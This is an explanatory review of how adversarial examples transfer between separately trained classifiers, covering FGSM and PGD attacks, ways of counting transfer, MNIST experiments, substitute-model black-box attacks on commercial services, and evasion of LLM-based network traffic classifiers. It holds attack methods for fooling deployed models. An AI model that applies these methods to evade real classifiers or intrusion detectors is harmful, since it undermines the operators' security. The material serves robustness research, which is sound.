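# Transferability of adversarial examples between independently trained models

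## What it means for an adversarial example to transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true class has not changed. The input is usually a photograph, and small changes to its pixel values, often too faint for a person to notice, turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also reported what researchers call transfer: an example computed against one neural network often fooled another that had a different number of layers, had started from different random weights or had been trained on different images.

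Transfer matters for security because an attacker who cannot inspect a company's classifier can still attack it by training a similar one, computing adversarial examples on it and submitting them to the company. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) calls transfer an obstacle to secure deployment for this reason. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) treats a low transfer rate between two classifiers as a possible basis for defense, since the same images rarely fool both.

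Transfer also bears on what models learn. If a network's mistakes were accidents of its own training run, an adversarial example built for one network should have little effect on another, which Szegedy and colleagues considered the natural expectation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added that different models often assign the same wrong class to an adversarial example. They concluded that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts that determine the right label. Transfer alone does not establish that conclusion. It shows only that two models have something in common, which could be, for example, the training data, the architecture or the training procedure.

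### From a classifier to an attack

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a list of pixel values, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this by assigning a probability to every class and returning the most probable one. Its loss, L(x, y), measures how bad the output is when the true class is y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives y, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

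Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss on a fixed set of images. An attack then adjusts an image to raise the loss, leaving the weights unchanged. To do this, the attacker needs the input gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), which has one entry for each pixel value, giving how fast the loss rises as that value increases.

The attacker must also keep the change small, since otherwise they could swap the photograph for another. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change in a stated norm. The max norm, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Digital images usually have 256 brightness levels, so a max-norm budget of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by as much as eight levels. The allowed images then form a small box around the original.

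Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attack works because the loss is roughly linear close to x. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, the loss therefore rises most when every value changes by the full ε in the direction that increases it, and thousands of tiny increases add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of pixels even though the change to each pixel stays the same.

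The iterative attack, now usually called I-FGSM, comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. It begins at x₀ = x and repeats a smaller step of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The projection Π moves any value outside the box to the nearest allowed value. Taking many steps works better than taking one because the loss surface is curved, so the gradient changes as the image moves, and each step recomputes it. A targeted version uses the loss for the class the attacker wants and subtracts the step.

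The closely related projected gradient descent (PGD) attack typically starts from a random point in the box. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Their conjecture is about attacks on the model that supplies the gradients, and a perturbation closely fitted to that model may work less well on another.

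Most of the experiments use images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 grey pixels. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks, with 3,072 values per image. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers often draw their test images from its 50,000-image validation set.

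### Source, victim and independence

The attacker computes the perturbation on the source model, also called the surrogate or substitute model, and then gives the finished example to the victim model, which was trained separately. The attacker does not use the victim's gradients or adjust the perturbation based on its outputs.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim returns any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim returns the wrong class that the attacker chose in advance. On ImageNet, 999 classes count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen et al., 2016) therefore scores them separately. For untargeted attacks, it reports the share of adversarial images that the victim still classified correctly, so a low figure means strong transfer. For targeted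 attacks, it reports the share that the victim placed in the chosen class.

"Independently trained" covers several situations, some more demanding than others. Two networks may share an architecture and a training set and differ only in their random starting weights. They may learn from disjoint data, as when Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. They may have different architectures. Two models may also come from different learning algorithms. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, compared a neural network with logistic regression and a support vector machine, two older and simpler kinds of classifier.

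Studies on ImageNet mostly vary the architecture and keep the data the same. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard assumption that the attacker has either the victim's training data or a model trained on the same dataset. A high transfer rate between two such networks could result from the shared data, from a tendency that networks would show on any data, or both. Some doubt remains even when the networks are trained on disjoint halves of MNIST, since both halves come from the same collection and their images were prepared in the same way.

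### How to count a transfer

Suppose a researcher perturbs 100 images on a source model that classified all of them correctly. The victim had already misclassified 20 of the unaltered images. The attack fools the source on 75 images: 60 of the 80 that the victim used to get right, and 15 of the 20 that it did not. On the perturbed images the victim makes 32 errors, the 20 old ones and 12 new ones, and all 12 new ones fall on images that also fooled the source. The transfer rate could be any of these:

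| What counts as a success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any victim error (32) | All 100 images | 32% |
| Any victim error on an image that fooled the source (27) | The 75 images that fooled the source | 36% |
| A new victim error (12) | The 80 images that both models first classified correctly | 15% |
| A new victim error on an image that fooled the source (12) | The 60 of those 80 that fooled the source | 20% |

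All four kinds of count appear in the literature. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) define success by the first in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) use the second as their "fooling rate" in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* gives a formula for the third. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) define transfer in a way that fits the fourth in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*. They require that the example be adversarial for the source and that both models classified the original image correctly.

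Under the first rule, an attack that changed nothing would score 20%. The rule can also rank victims in the wrong order. A second victim might misclassify only 5 of the clean images and make 20 new errors under attack. Its total of 25 errors looks better than the first victim's 32, but it lost 20 of its 95 correct answers (21%), while the first lost 12 of 80 (15%). *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the victim first classified correctly, to separate failures caused by the attack from errors that were already there. *TREND* (2020) points out that an accurate source yields more adversarial images to begin with, and an accurate victim has more correct answers to lose.

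The choice between the third and fourth rules depends on the question. The third suits someone defending a system, who wants to know how many of its correct answers an attack would turn into errors. To find out whether two models share weaknesses, the fourth is better, because an image that never fooled the source is no evidence of a shared weakness or the lack of one. The two rules give nearly the same result for a strong iterative attack but can differ widely for a one-step attack. In the 2026 benchmark, FGSM fooled its own source on 49.2% of images, against 99.6% for I-FGSM.

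A common remedy is to test only on images that every model in the study classifies correctly, which makes the first and third rules give the same number. Liu and colleagues used 100 such images, and Li and colleagues used 5,000. With seven models, Ozbulak and colleagues could keep only 19,025 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images (38%), and the discarded images were the harder ones, since at least one model had misclassified each of them. Adding another model can shrink the set further. Li and colleagues reported the victims' accuracy instead of a success rate partly so that others could add victims later without redoing the selection.

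### The noise control and the budget

Some images lie so close to a decision boundary that almost any perturbation changes their predicted class. A victim model's error on an adversarial image is therefore weak evidence of transfer unless we also know how the model responds to random noise of the same size. The noise matches the adversarial perturbation in size but not in direction, so the difference between the two error rates measures what the source model's gradient contributed.

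FGSM should raise the loss much more than random noise does. To a linear approximation, it raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Noise that adds or subtracts ε at each pixel value with equal probability doesn't change the loss on average, because the rises and falls cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues note this for any noise that averages zero. If the gradient's n entries are of similar size, the typical random fluctuation in the loss is √n times smaller than FGSM's effect, a factor of 28 for an MNIST image and 55 for one from CIFAR-10. This noise is the fairest match for FGSM because it has the same ℓ2 length, while noise spread evenly between −ε and ε is about 40% shorter.

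The control on digits came out as this reasoning predicts. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise about as large as their adversarial perturbations, and three networks misclassified between 2.2% and 2.6% of the test images, hardly more than the 2.0% to 2.1% they got wrong without it. On ImageNet, however, with a far larger budget of 38/255, Ozbulak and colleagues found that ordinary noise or a change of contrast changed the prediction of at least one of their seven models on 9,615 of the 19,025 images. That figure pools seven models and three kinds of distortion, so it can't be compared with the transfer rate for a single pair. But adversarial examples made from those images also transferred far more often than examples made from the rest, so a study that happened to draw many of them would report inflated transfer rates.

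Rates measured at different perturbation budgets are not comparable either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran seven attacks from one source, a standard image network called ResNet-50, against three other networks. The best attack averaged 71.9% at 16/255. It was still the best at 4/255, but averaged only 14.3%. No conversion factor would make the rates comparable, because the attack that ranked second at 16/255 ranked fourth at 4/255.

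Wang, Zheng and colleagues suspect that attacks succeed at 16/255 partly because they damage the image, which would hurt any model whether or not it shared a weakness with the source. But in their own results, plain PGD had an average success rate of only 6.2% under the same 16/255 limit, so the size of the change alone does not explain the stronger attacks' success. Those attacks may still damage more of the image within that limit.

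The customary budget has also shrunk. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes a shift from 16/255 to 8/255 and even 4/255, so an older transfer rate may be higher simply because the test allowed larger perturbations. Budgets are even harder to compare across datasets. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, about 64 brightness levels out of 255, arguing that each pixel there is roughly either ink or no ink and that people can still read the digit. Kurakin and colleagues went no higher than 16 levels in most of their experiments on ImageNet photographs, because up to that point a viewer sees at most a little noise.

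## Digit networks trained on separate data, 2013 to 2015

Szegedy and colleagues set no perturbation budget in their MNIST experiments. Given an image x and a wrong class l, they looked for the smallest change r, by Euclidean length, that would move the image into class l while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard for a neural network, so they minimised

c‖r‖ + L(x + r, l)

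and searched over the constant c, which sets how heavily the size of the change counts against the loss for class l. They reported each perturbation's size as the root mean square change per pixel. A typical value was 0.06, or about 15 brightness levels out of 255.

A perturbation found this way stops just past the source model's decision boundary. If the victim model's boundary is even slightly farther out in the same direction, the victim still classifies the digit correctly, so tests with these small perturbations can miss a weakness that the two models share.

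### Six classifiers tested against each other

The first experiment used six models. Three were linear softmax classifiers, which compute one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and turn the ten sums into probabilities. They differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two were networks with two hidden layers, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. The sixth was a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. Szegedy and colleagues perturbed training images until one model misclassified all of them, then recorded the total error of each other model on those images.

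Some results show clear transfer. Examples made on the 200-unit network with perturbations of size 0.065 caused 20.3% error on the 100-unit network. The 100-unit network had made no errors on the clean training images, and it made none under larger Gaussian noise of size 0.1.

Other entries in the table are weak evidence of transfer because the victim's error was about as high on clean images. The linear classifier with the heaviest weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the examples made on the 100-unit network and 21.2% of the unaltered training images. The linear classifier with medium weight decay misclassified 11.7% of the examples made on the one with light weight decay and 10% of clean images. Most percentages in the table are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests about 256 images per entry. A rate near 20% would then be uncertain by about five points either way, which may be why the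 classifier with the heaviest weight decay had only 18.3% error under noise, less than on clean images.

Transfer was also asymmetric. Examples made on the heavily penalised linear classifier caused 48.1% error on the 100-unit network, while examples made on the network had no visible effect on the classifier. Perturbation size partly explains this, since the average was 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.058 for the network. But size can't be the whole reason, because noise of size 0.3 caused only 5% error on the same network.

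### Two halves of MNIST

All six models had learned from the same images, which might have caused their shared errors. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the training set into two disjoint halves, A and B, and trained a 100-100-10 network (two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs) on each. They trained a third network, with layers of 123 and 456 units, on half A. This time they perturbed test images, which no network had trained on. They also repeated the test with every perturbation enlarged to 0.1, which is about two-thirds larger than 0.06, although the paper puts the increase at 40%.

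| Source | Victim | Victim error, smallest perturbation | Victim error, enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10, half A | 123-456-10, half A | 26.2% | 98% |
| 123-456-10, half A | 100-100-10, half A | 6.25% | 96% |
| 100-100-10, half A | 100-100-10, half B | 5.9% | 43% |
| 123-456-10, half A | 100-100-10, half B | 5.1% | 22% |
| 100-100-10, half B | 100-100-10, half A | 8.2% | 27% |
| 100-100-10, half B | 123-456-10, half A | 8.2% | 50% |
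| Gaussian noise of about the same size | All three | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

Adversarial examples with the smallest perturbations transferred slightly between networks trained on different halves of the data. Examples made for the 100-100-10 network trained on half A caused 5.9% error on a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for noise. On 256 images, that is 15 errors compared with about six. Larger perturbations made the difference clear, causing 43% error compared with 2.7% for noise. The two networks shared no training images, so overfitting to particular images cannot explain the transfer.

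Shared training data still made a large difference. At the larger perturbation size, adversarial examples transferred between the two half-A networks at rates of 96% and 98%, despite the networks' different layer sizes, compared with 22% to 50% between networks trained on different halves. The experiment used only three networks, each trained once, so it doesn't show how much of that gap would recur with another split of the data.

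### Rare pockets or broad regions

Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network could classify new digits accurately and yet misclassify an image close to almost every one of them. They conjectured that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of the input space. The pockets would be so improbable that a test set almost never includes a point from one, but so densely scattered that one lies near virtually every test image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. A real number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational, yet there are rational numbers as close to it as you like.

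Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy with rational numbers into a classifier that decides whether a number is positive or negative, correctly for every irrational number and wrongly for every rational one. It would pass any test on randomly chosen real numbers, yet every test number would have an adversarial example arbitrarily close to it. The example doesn't explain why training a network would produce such a rule, and Szegedy and colleagues had offered only the high nonlinearity of deep networks as an explanation.

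Transfer makes it harder to believe that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, because two networks trained on different digit images would need to have those pockets in the same places. Goodfellow and colleagues asked why several highly nonlinear models with excess capacity should give the same wrong label to the same unusual points. The experiment on the two halves also counts against small pockets, because each source network still misclassified 100% of its own adversarial examples after the perturbations had grown by two-thirds, which should have moved them out of a small pocket.

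Goodfellow and colleagues followed one image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and found that the wrong predictions held over a wide range of ε. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested random directions instead, adding noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two trained on MNIST and one on ImageNet. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation to move all the images out of the adversarial class. The regions around clean images were even more stable. Tramèr and colleagues later estimated that an adversarial region has about 25 independent directions.

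More recent work departs even further from the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and followed a CIFAR-10 network's gradients until it assigned the image to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. The resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of one class vary along about 10 by the same measure. On this account, every image is close to a region assigned to a wrong class, as the 2013 conjecture held, but the reason is that each class's region extends in almost every direction.

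### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Engineers favour units that behave linearly because these are easier to train. They also tune sigmoid networks, the kind Szegedy and colleagues had used on digits, to stay mostly within their near-linear range. In a linear model, many small changes to the input add up, as the formula εmn shows.

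Suppose a classifier has four inputs and weights w = (2, −1, 1, −2), and returns class A when the score w·x is positive and class B when it is negative. For x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) the score is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.1, so the answer is A. FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves each input against the sign of its weight:

δ = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1)

w·δ = −0.1 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) = −0.6

The score drops to −0.5 and the answer becomes B. The weights have an average size of 1.5, so the score shifts by εmn = 0.1 × 1.5 × 4 = 0.6. With 784 inputs and the same average weight, moving each input by about 0.0005 would shift the score by the same amount.

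A second classifier, with weights v = (−1, −1, 3, −1), also gives the original x a score of 0.1. The same perturbation changes that score by 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4, so this classifier switches to B as well. The two sets of weights are not very similar, since they have opposite signs on the first input and the cosine of the angle between them is only 0.37. To transfer, a perturbation only has to move the victim's score across zero.

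The cosine is the same whichever model is the source, so it can't explain asymmetric transfer, but how far the victim's score must move can. Goodfellow and colleagues found clear asymmetry using the same perturbation budget, 0.25, in both directions. Examples made on an ordinary network caused 19.6% error on an adversarially trained one, while examples made on the adversarially trained network caused 40.9% error on the ordinary one.

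### Does the effect grow with the number of pixels?

Tanay and Griffin objected that the classifier's score also grows as pixels are added, so the perturbation's effect relative to the score stays constant. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. At both sizes, it took a change of about 0.16 per pixel to make the classifier get 99% of the test digits wrong, although the larger images had about 50 times as many pixels.

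In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected the rate at which εmn grows with n. Networks normally start training with weights of typical size 1/√n, so m shrinks as n rises and εmn grows only like √n. They proved this for networks before training and found that the pattern persisted afterwards, though stronger regularisation weakened it. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) reports that even a single linear layer became more vulnerable as MNIST images were enlarged, the opposite of what Tanay and Griffin had found.

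The results need not conflict, because extra pixels can make a model more vulnerable, but whether they do depends on the weights it learns. If someone copies every pixel 50 times and divides its weight equally among the copies, the score and the effect of FGSM stay the same. If the total size of the weights increases instead, so does the vulnerability.

Linearity also does not guarantee adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of images with random noise in the left half and a right half that was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its classification, an attacker has to shift the right half past mid-grey, which anyone would notice. Whether a linear model has adversarial examples therefore depends on the weights it learns, and transfer depends on whether separately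 trained models learn similar weights.

### One linear classifier behind many networks

Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set, and that this classifier is much the same when learned from different subsets of the data because learning generalises. Tanay and Griffin rejected the linear explanation, but their results make the idea more concrete. Their linear weights for telling 3s from 7s looked roughly like the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, and those averages should hardly differ between two halves of MNIST.

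The earlier experiment on six classifiers only partly supports the hypothesis. If networks resemble linear classifiers, examples made on a linear classifier should fool them. Examples made on the linear classifier with light weight decay, with perturbations of 0.062, caused 2% and 3.9% error on the two sigmoid networks. With medium weight decay and perturbations of 0.1, the error rates rose to 35.9% and 27.3%. Weight decay and perturbation size increased together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a better direction from that of a larger perturbation.

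Goodfellow and colleagues tested their hypothesis by checking whether different models make the same mistake. They generated adversarial examples on a deep maxout network, whose units each return the largest of several linear functions, and gave them to two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The RBF network is far from linear because each unit responds only to inputs near a stored point.

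| Victim | Same wrong class, out of all the maxout network's errors | Same wrong class, out of errors that both models made |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF | 16.0% | 54.3% |

The paper does not state the transfer rate, but dividing the first column by the second gives about 65% for the softmax classifier and 29% for the RBF network. The second column is the better test of the hypothesis because it does not depend on how often each victim was fooled. The linear softmax classifier matched the maxout network's wrong answers far more often than the RBF network did, as the hypothesis predicts.

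Such agreement can have other causes, however. Models choosing evenly and independently among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time, but some digits are easier to confuse than others. Two classifiers might both take a damaged 4 for a 9 simply because 4s look like 9s. The RBF network's 54.3% is a reason for caution, because it is high for a model chosen as the nonlinear comparison. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier on 53.6% of their shared errors. Goodfellow and colleagues took this to mean that the RBF network is itself partly linear, but resemblance between digits could also produce high agreement. Comparing the models' mistakes on ordinary test images would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

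In a separate experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether averaging several networks would cancel out their individual quirks. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST with different random seeds and combined them into one classifier. Examples designed to fool all twelve at once caused 91.1% error on the combination, and examples designed against a single member caused 87.9%. An attacker with just one of the networks could therefore do almost as well as an attacker with all twelve, so the part of a perturbation that works only on its source network must be small in this setting. The setting favoured transfer because the networks shared an architecture and a training set, and the perturbation budget was 0.25. Transfer had been far weaker between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, with smaller perturbations.

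Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain all of the maxout network's mistakes, or all of those that transfer to other models. About a third of the maxout network's adversarial examples did not fool the softmax classifier, and when both models were wrong, they chose different digits 15.4% of the time. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues attributed such differing mistakes to models using the same patterns differently, where those patterns are predictive but meaningless to humans.

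Salvatore and colleagues point out that the linear account also does not easily explain why iterative attacks beat FGSM, since that advantage depends on the loss being curved. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that the input gradients of different networks are nearly orthogonal, which is hard to explain if the networks all approximate the same linear classifier.

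## Transfer between different learning algorithms

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested the linear explanation more broadly in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. They compared five learning algorithms on MNIST, including pairs in which neither model was a neural network.

Their neural network was convolutional, so its early layers apply the same small filters across the whole image. Logistic regression is the same kind of model as the linear softmax classifiers in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment. A linear support vector machine (SVM) also scores each digit with a weighted sum, but training sets the weights to keep the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest training images. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each on the brightness of one pixel. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the most similar training image.

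### Attacking a model that has no gradient

FGSM works directly on the network and on logistic regression. For the SVM, Papernot and colleagues moved each image straight towards the boundary, against the weights w for its correct digit:

x* = x − ε · w/‖w‖

Here ε is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so it can't be compared directly with FGSM's per-pixel ε.

A nearest-neighbour classifier's output changes only when a different training image becomes the closest, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attack replaces the classifier with a smooth version in which every training image votes with weight e^(−d²), where d is its distance from the input. Close images still dominate the vote, but the output now changes gradually, so FGSM can use its gradient.

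To attack a decision tree, the attacker searches it for a nearby branch that ends in a different digit, then changes the pixels tested on the way to that branch. Suppose the last test for an image of a 4 is whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.4, and the tree classifies the image as a 9 if it is and a 4 if it isn't. The attacker brightens that pixel to just above 0.4, and the tree misclassifies the image as a 9. If the neighbouring branch also led only to 4s, the attacker would go up one level and look for another digit from there. The average total size of the changes was 1.05%, apparently as a share of the largest possible change, which would equal turning about eight of the 784 pixels from black to white.

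### The same algorithm on separate data

Papernot and colleagues split 50,000 training images into five disjoint sets of 10,000 and trained one model per algorithm on each set. They adjusted the attacks until each model misclassified nearly all of the 10,000 adversarial examples made against it. This took an ε of 0.3 for FGSM and a perturbation length of 1.5 for the SVM attack.

Every transfer rate between logistic regression models was above 94%, and the rates between neural networks were at least 49%. SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers were also vulnerable to each other's adversarial examples, but less so.

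The result for logistic regression is the least surprising. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows two logistic regression models that learned similar weights from different subsets of MNIST's 3s and 7s, so a perturbation that works against one should work against the other.

It is less clear why SVMs did better, since they are also linear. Papernot and colleagues suggested that the wide margin around an SVM's boundary protects it, but the SVM perturbations were also much smaller. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 with FGSM gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 8.4, or somewhat less after pixel values are clipped to their valid range, compared with 1.5 for the SVM attack. The SVM examples may have stopped short of the other SVMs' boundaries, as Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations could have done. The decision tree results have a similar problem, because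 the attack changes only the few pixels that one tree tests, and another tree may test different ones.

### Across algorithms

To compare algorithms, Papernot and colleagues trained one model of each kind on the same full set of 50,000 images. They used an ε of 0.25 for FGSM and a length of 5 for the SVM attack, which gave perturbations of about the same total size, 11.5% on average. The decision-tree attack had no size setting, and its perturbations stayed at 1.05%.

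| Source | Victim | Victim error |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SVM | 91.43% |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87.42% |
| Logistic regression | Vote of all five models | 44.14% |
| Any of the five | Decision tree | 47.20% to 89.29% |
| Any of the five | Neural network | 0.82% to 38.27% |

The decision tree was the easiest model to fool, and the neural network was the hardest. The nearest-neighbour classifier was also hard to fool with adversarial examples made using other algorithms. Examples made using logistic regression worked better than those made using the neural network against every model except the neural network itself.

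The comparison includes only one network, so the network-to-network result measures how often that model misclassifies examples made on itself. If the range in the last row includes this result, FGSM fooled its own source on at most 38.27% of the images. In that case, the network's low error reflects a weak attack as well as weak transfer, and some of the images tested on other models had never fooled the network they were made on. The lowest figure, 0.82%, is about the error a good convolutional network makes on unaltered digits, so examples from that source had essentially no effect.

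The high transfer rate from logistic regression to the SVM fits the linear explanation, but both models are linear and were trained on the same images. Transfer from logistic regression to the neural network is a harder test, and that rate was below 38.27%. If the network were close to a linear classifier, examples that fooled an SVM nine times out of ten should have fooled the network more often.

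*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) also found weak transfer from SVMs to neural networks, using random perturbations as a control. It compared linear SVMs with 50 neural networks, each trained on 10,000 random MNIST images, and used FGSM to make 1,000 examples on each classifier at each perturbation budget. Examples made on SVMs fooled the networks only slightly more often than random perturbations did. Examples made on the networks fooled SVMs much more often than random perturbations did, though less often than examples made on other SVMs.

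### Whether the large budgets inflate the rates

Budgets of 0.25 and 0.3 are large, even for digits. Goodfellow measured the distances between MNIST digits of different classes, leaving out 1s because many of them look like 7s. In the closest pair by the max norm, the pixel that differs most differs by 0.76. Changing each pixel by up to 0.3 can't turn either digit into the other, or turn both into the same intermediate image, so by this measure the FGSM budget is safe.

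The SVM attack doesn't limit the change to each pixel, and the closest pair is 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance. A perturbation of length 5 exceeds that distance, so its size alone doesn't guarantee that a digit keeps its true class. That length is also more than three times the length at which nearly every SVM example fooled its own source model in the earlier test. Pushing an image so far past the source model's boundary makes it more likely to cross the victim's boundary too.

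The perturbation budgets almost certainly raised the rates, but they can't explain why the same examples fooled the SVM so much more often than the network. The experiment also lacks a noise control for each victim, which matters most for the decision tree. A tree compares single pixels with fixed thresholds, and FGSM changes nearly every pixel at once. Random changes of 0.25 might push enough pixels across those thresholds to cause many of the same errors. If so, the tree's 87.42% rate would reflect the fragility of trees more than what they share with logistic regression.

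### Substitute models trained on the victim's answers

An attacker who can send inputs to the victim can also train a source model to imitate it. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* and called the source model a substitute. In outline, the attacker collects a few images, labels them with the victim's outputs and trains the substitute on them. The attacker then adds a copy of each image, shifted in a direction that changes the substitute's output, and labels the copies the same way. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images of digits become 800 after three rounds.

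In 2016, attacks using a substitute model worked well against commercial services that trained classifiers on customers' data. A digit classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples. Using logistic regression as the substitute, with 800 queries and an ε of 0.3, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow reported misclassification rates of 96.19% for a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google. These rates include errors the classifiers would have made without the attack, since both misclassified about 8% of unaltered test digits. According to Amazon's documentation, its service used logistic regression, so the substitute and the target were both the kind of model that had transferred best in the earlier experiment.

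A substitute is not independently trained, because its labels, including the mistaken ones, come from the victim. Any resemblance between the two is therefore at least partly the result of copying. Goodfellow makes the same distinction, noting that an attacker who trains a model on their own data depends partly on luck for transfer, while one who imitates the victim can improve the rate by copying its decision boundary more accurately. The commercial rates show that imitation took few resources, but they are not evidence that models which never interacted learn the same weaknesses. Liu and colleagues' attack on Clarifai, another commercial service, tests that question more directly because they did not train their source models on its answers.

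Papernot, Jha and colleagues attributed the success of their attack to similar decision boundaries. The decision tree doesn't fit this explanation well. When Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow trained neural networks to imitate each of the five algorithms, the best substitute for the tree agreed with it on only 62.75% of test digits, while the best substitutes for the other four agreed on between 83.79% and 89.28%. Yet the tree was the easiest model to fool, which is another reason to suspect that its errors came partly from sensitivity to any large change.

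### From boosted trees to language models

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) tested transfer on computer network traffic, where the inputs are tables of measurements. It used five public intrusion-detection datasets released between 1999 and 2022. The source model was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The victims were seven large language models, a three-layer neural network and LightGBM, another boosted-tree classifier.

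The language models received each record as text, with phrases such as "1024B out", and replied with a class. Li describes four of the seven as general models with no extra training on the traffic data. But Li later attributes a result for Llama 3, one of the four, to its training on the prompt format, so it's uncertain how independent the four were of the datasets.

Li scaled every measurement to between 0 and 1 and changed only those the traffic's sender controls, such as the number of packets sent. To estimate a gradient for XGBoost, the attack raised one measurement at a time by 0.001 and recorded the change in loss. It then took PGD steps within budgets from 0.01 to 0.50. The success rate is the share of correctly classified records that the victim misclassified after the attack. The table averages results over the budgets and includes language models only on datasets where they classified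 clean records reasonably well.

| Dataset | Language models, average | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1% | 47.8% | 22.2% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8% | 44.1% | 3.9% |

The language models were fooled far more often than the neural network on every dataset, which is the opposite of what similarity to the source model would predict. On clean records, the neural network gave the same answer as XGBoost at least 72% of the time, and the language models at most 68%. Changing the source made little difference. Across eight combinations of language model and dataset, the average success rate was 50.1% for examples made on XGBoost, 49.6% for a neural network and 50.5% for logistic regression. Li took this as a sign that the result was not peculiar to XGBoost,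 but the rates would also be similar if almost any change to a record made the language models err.

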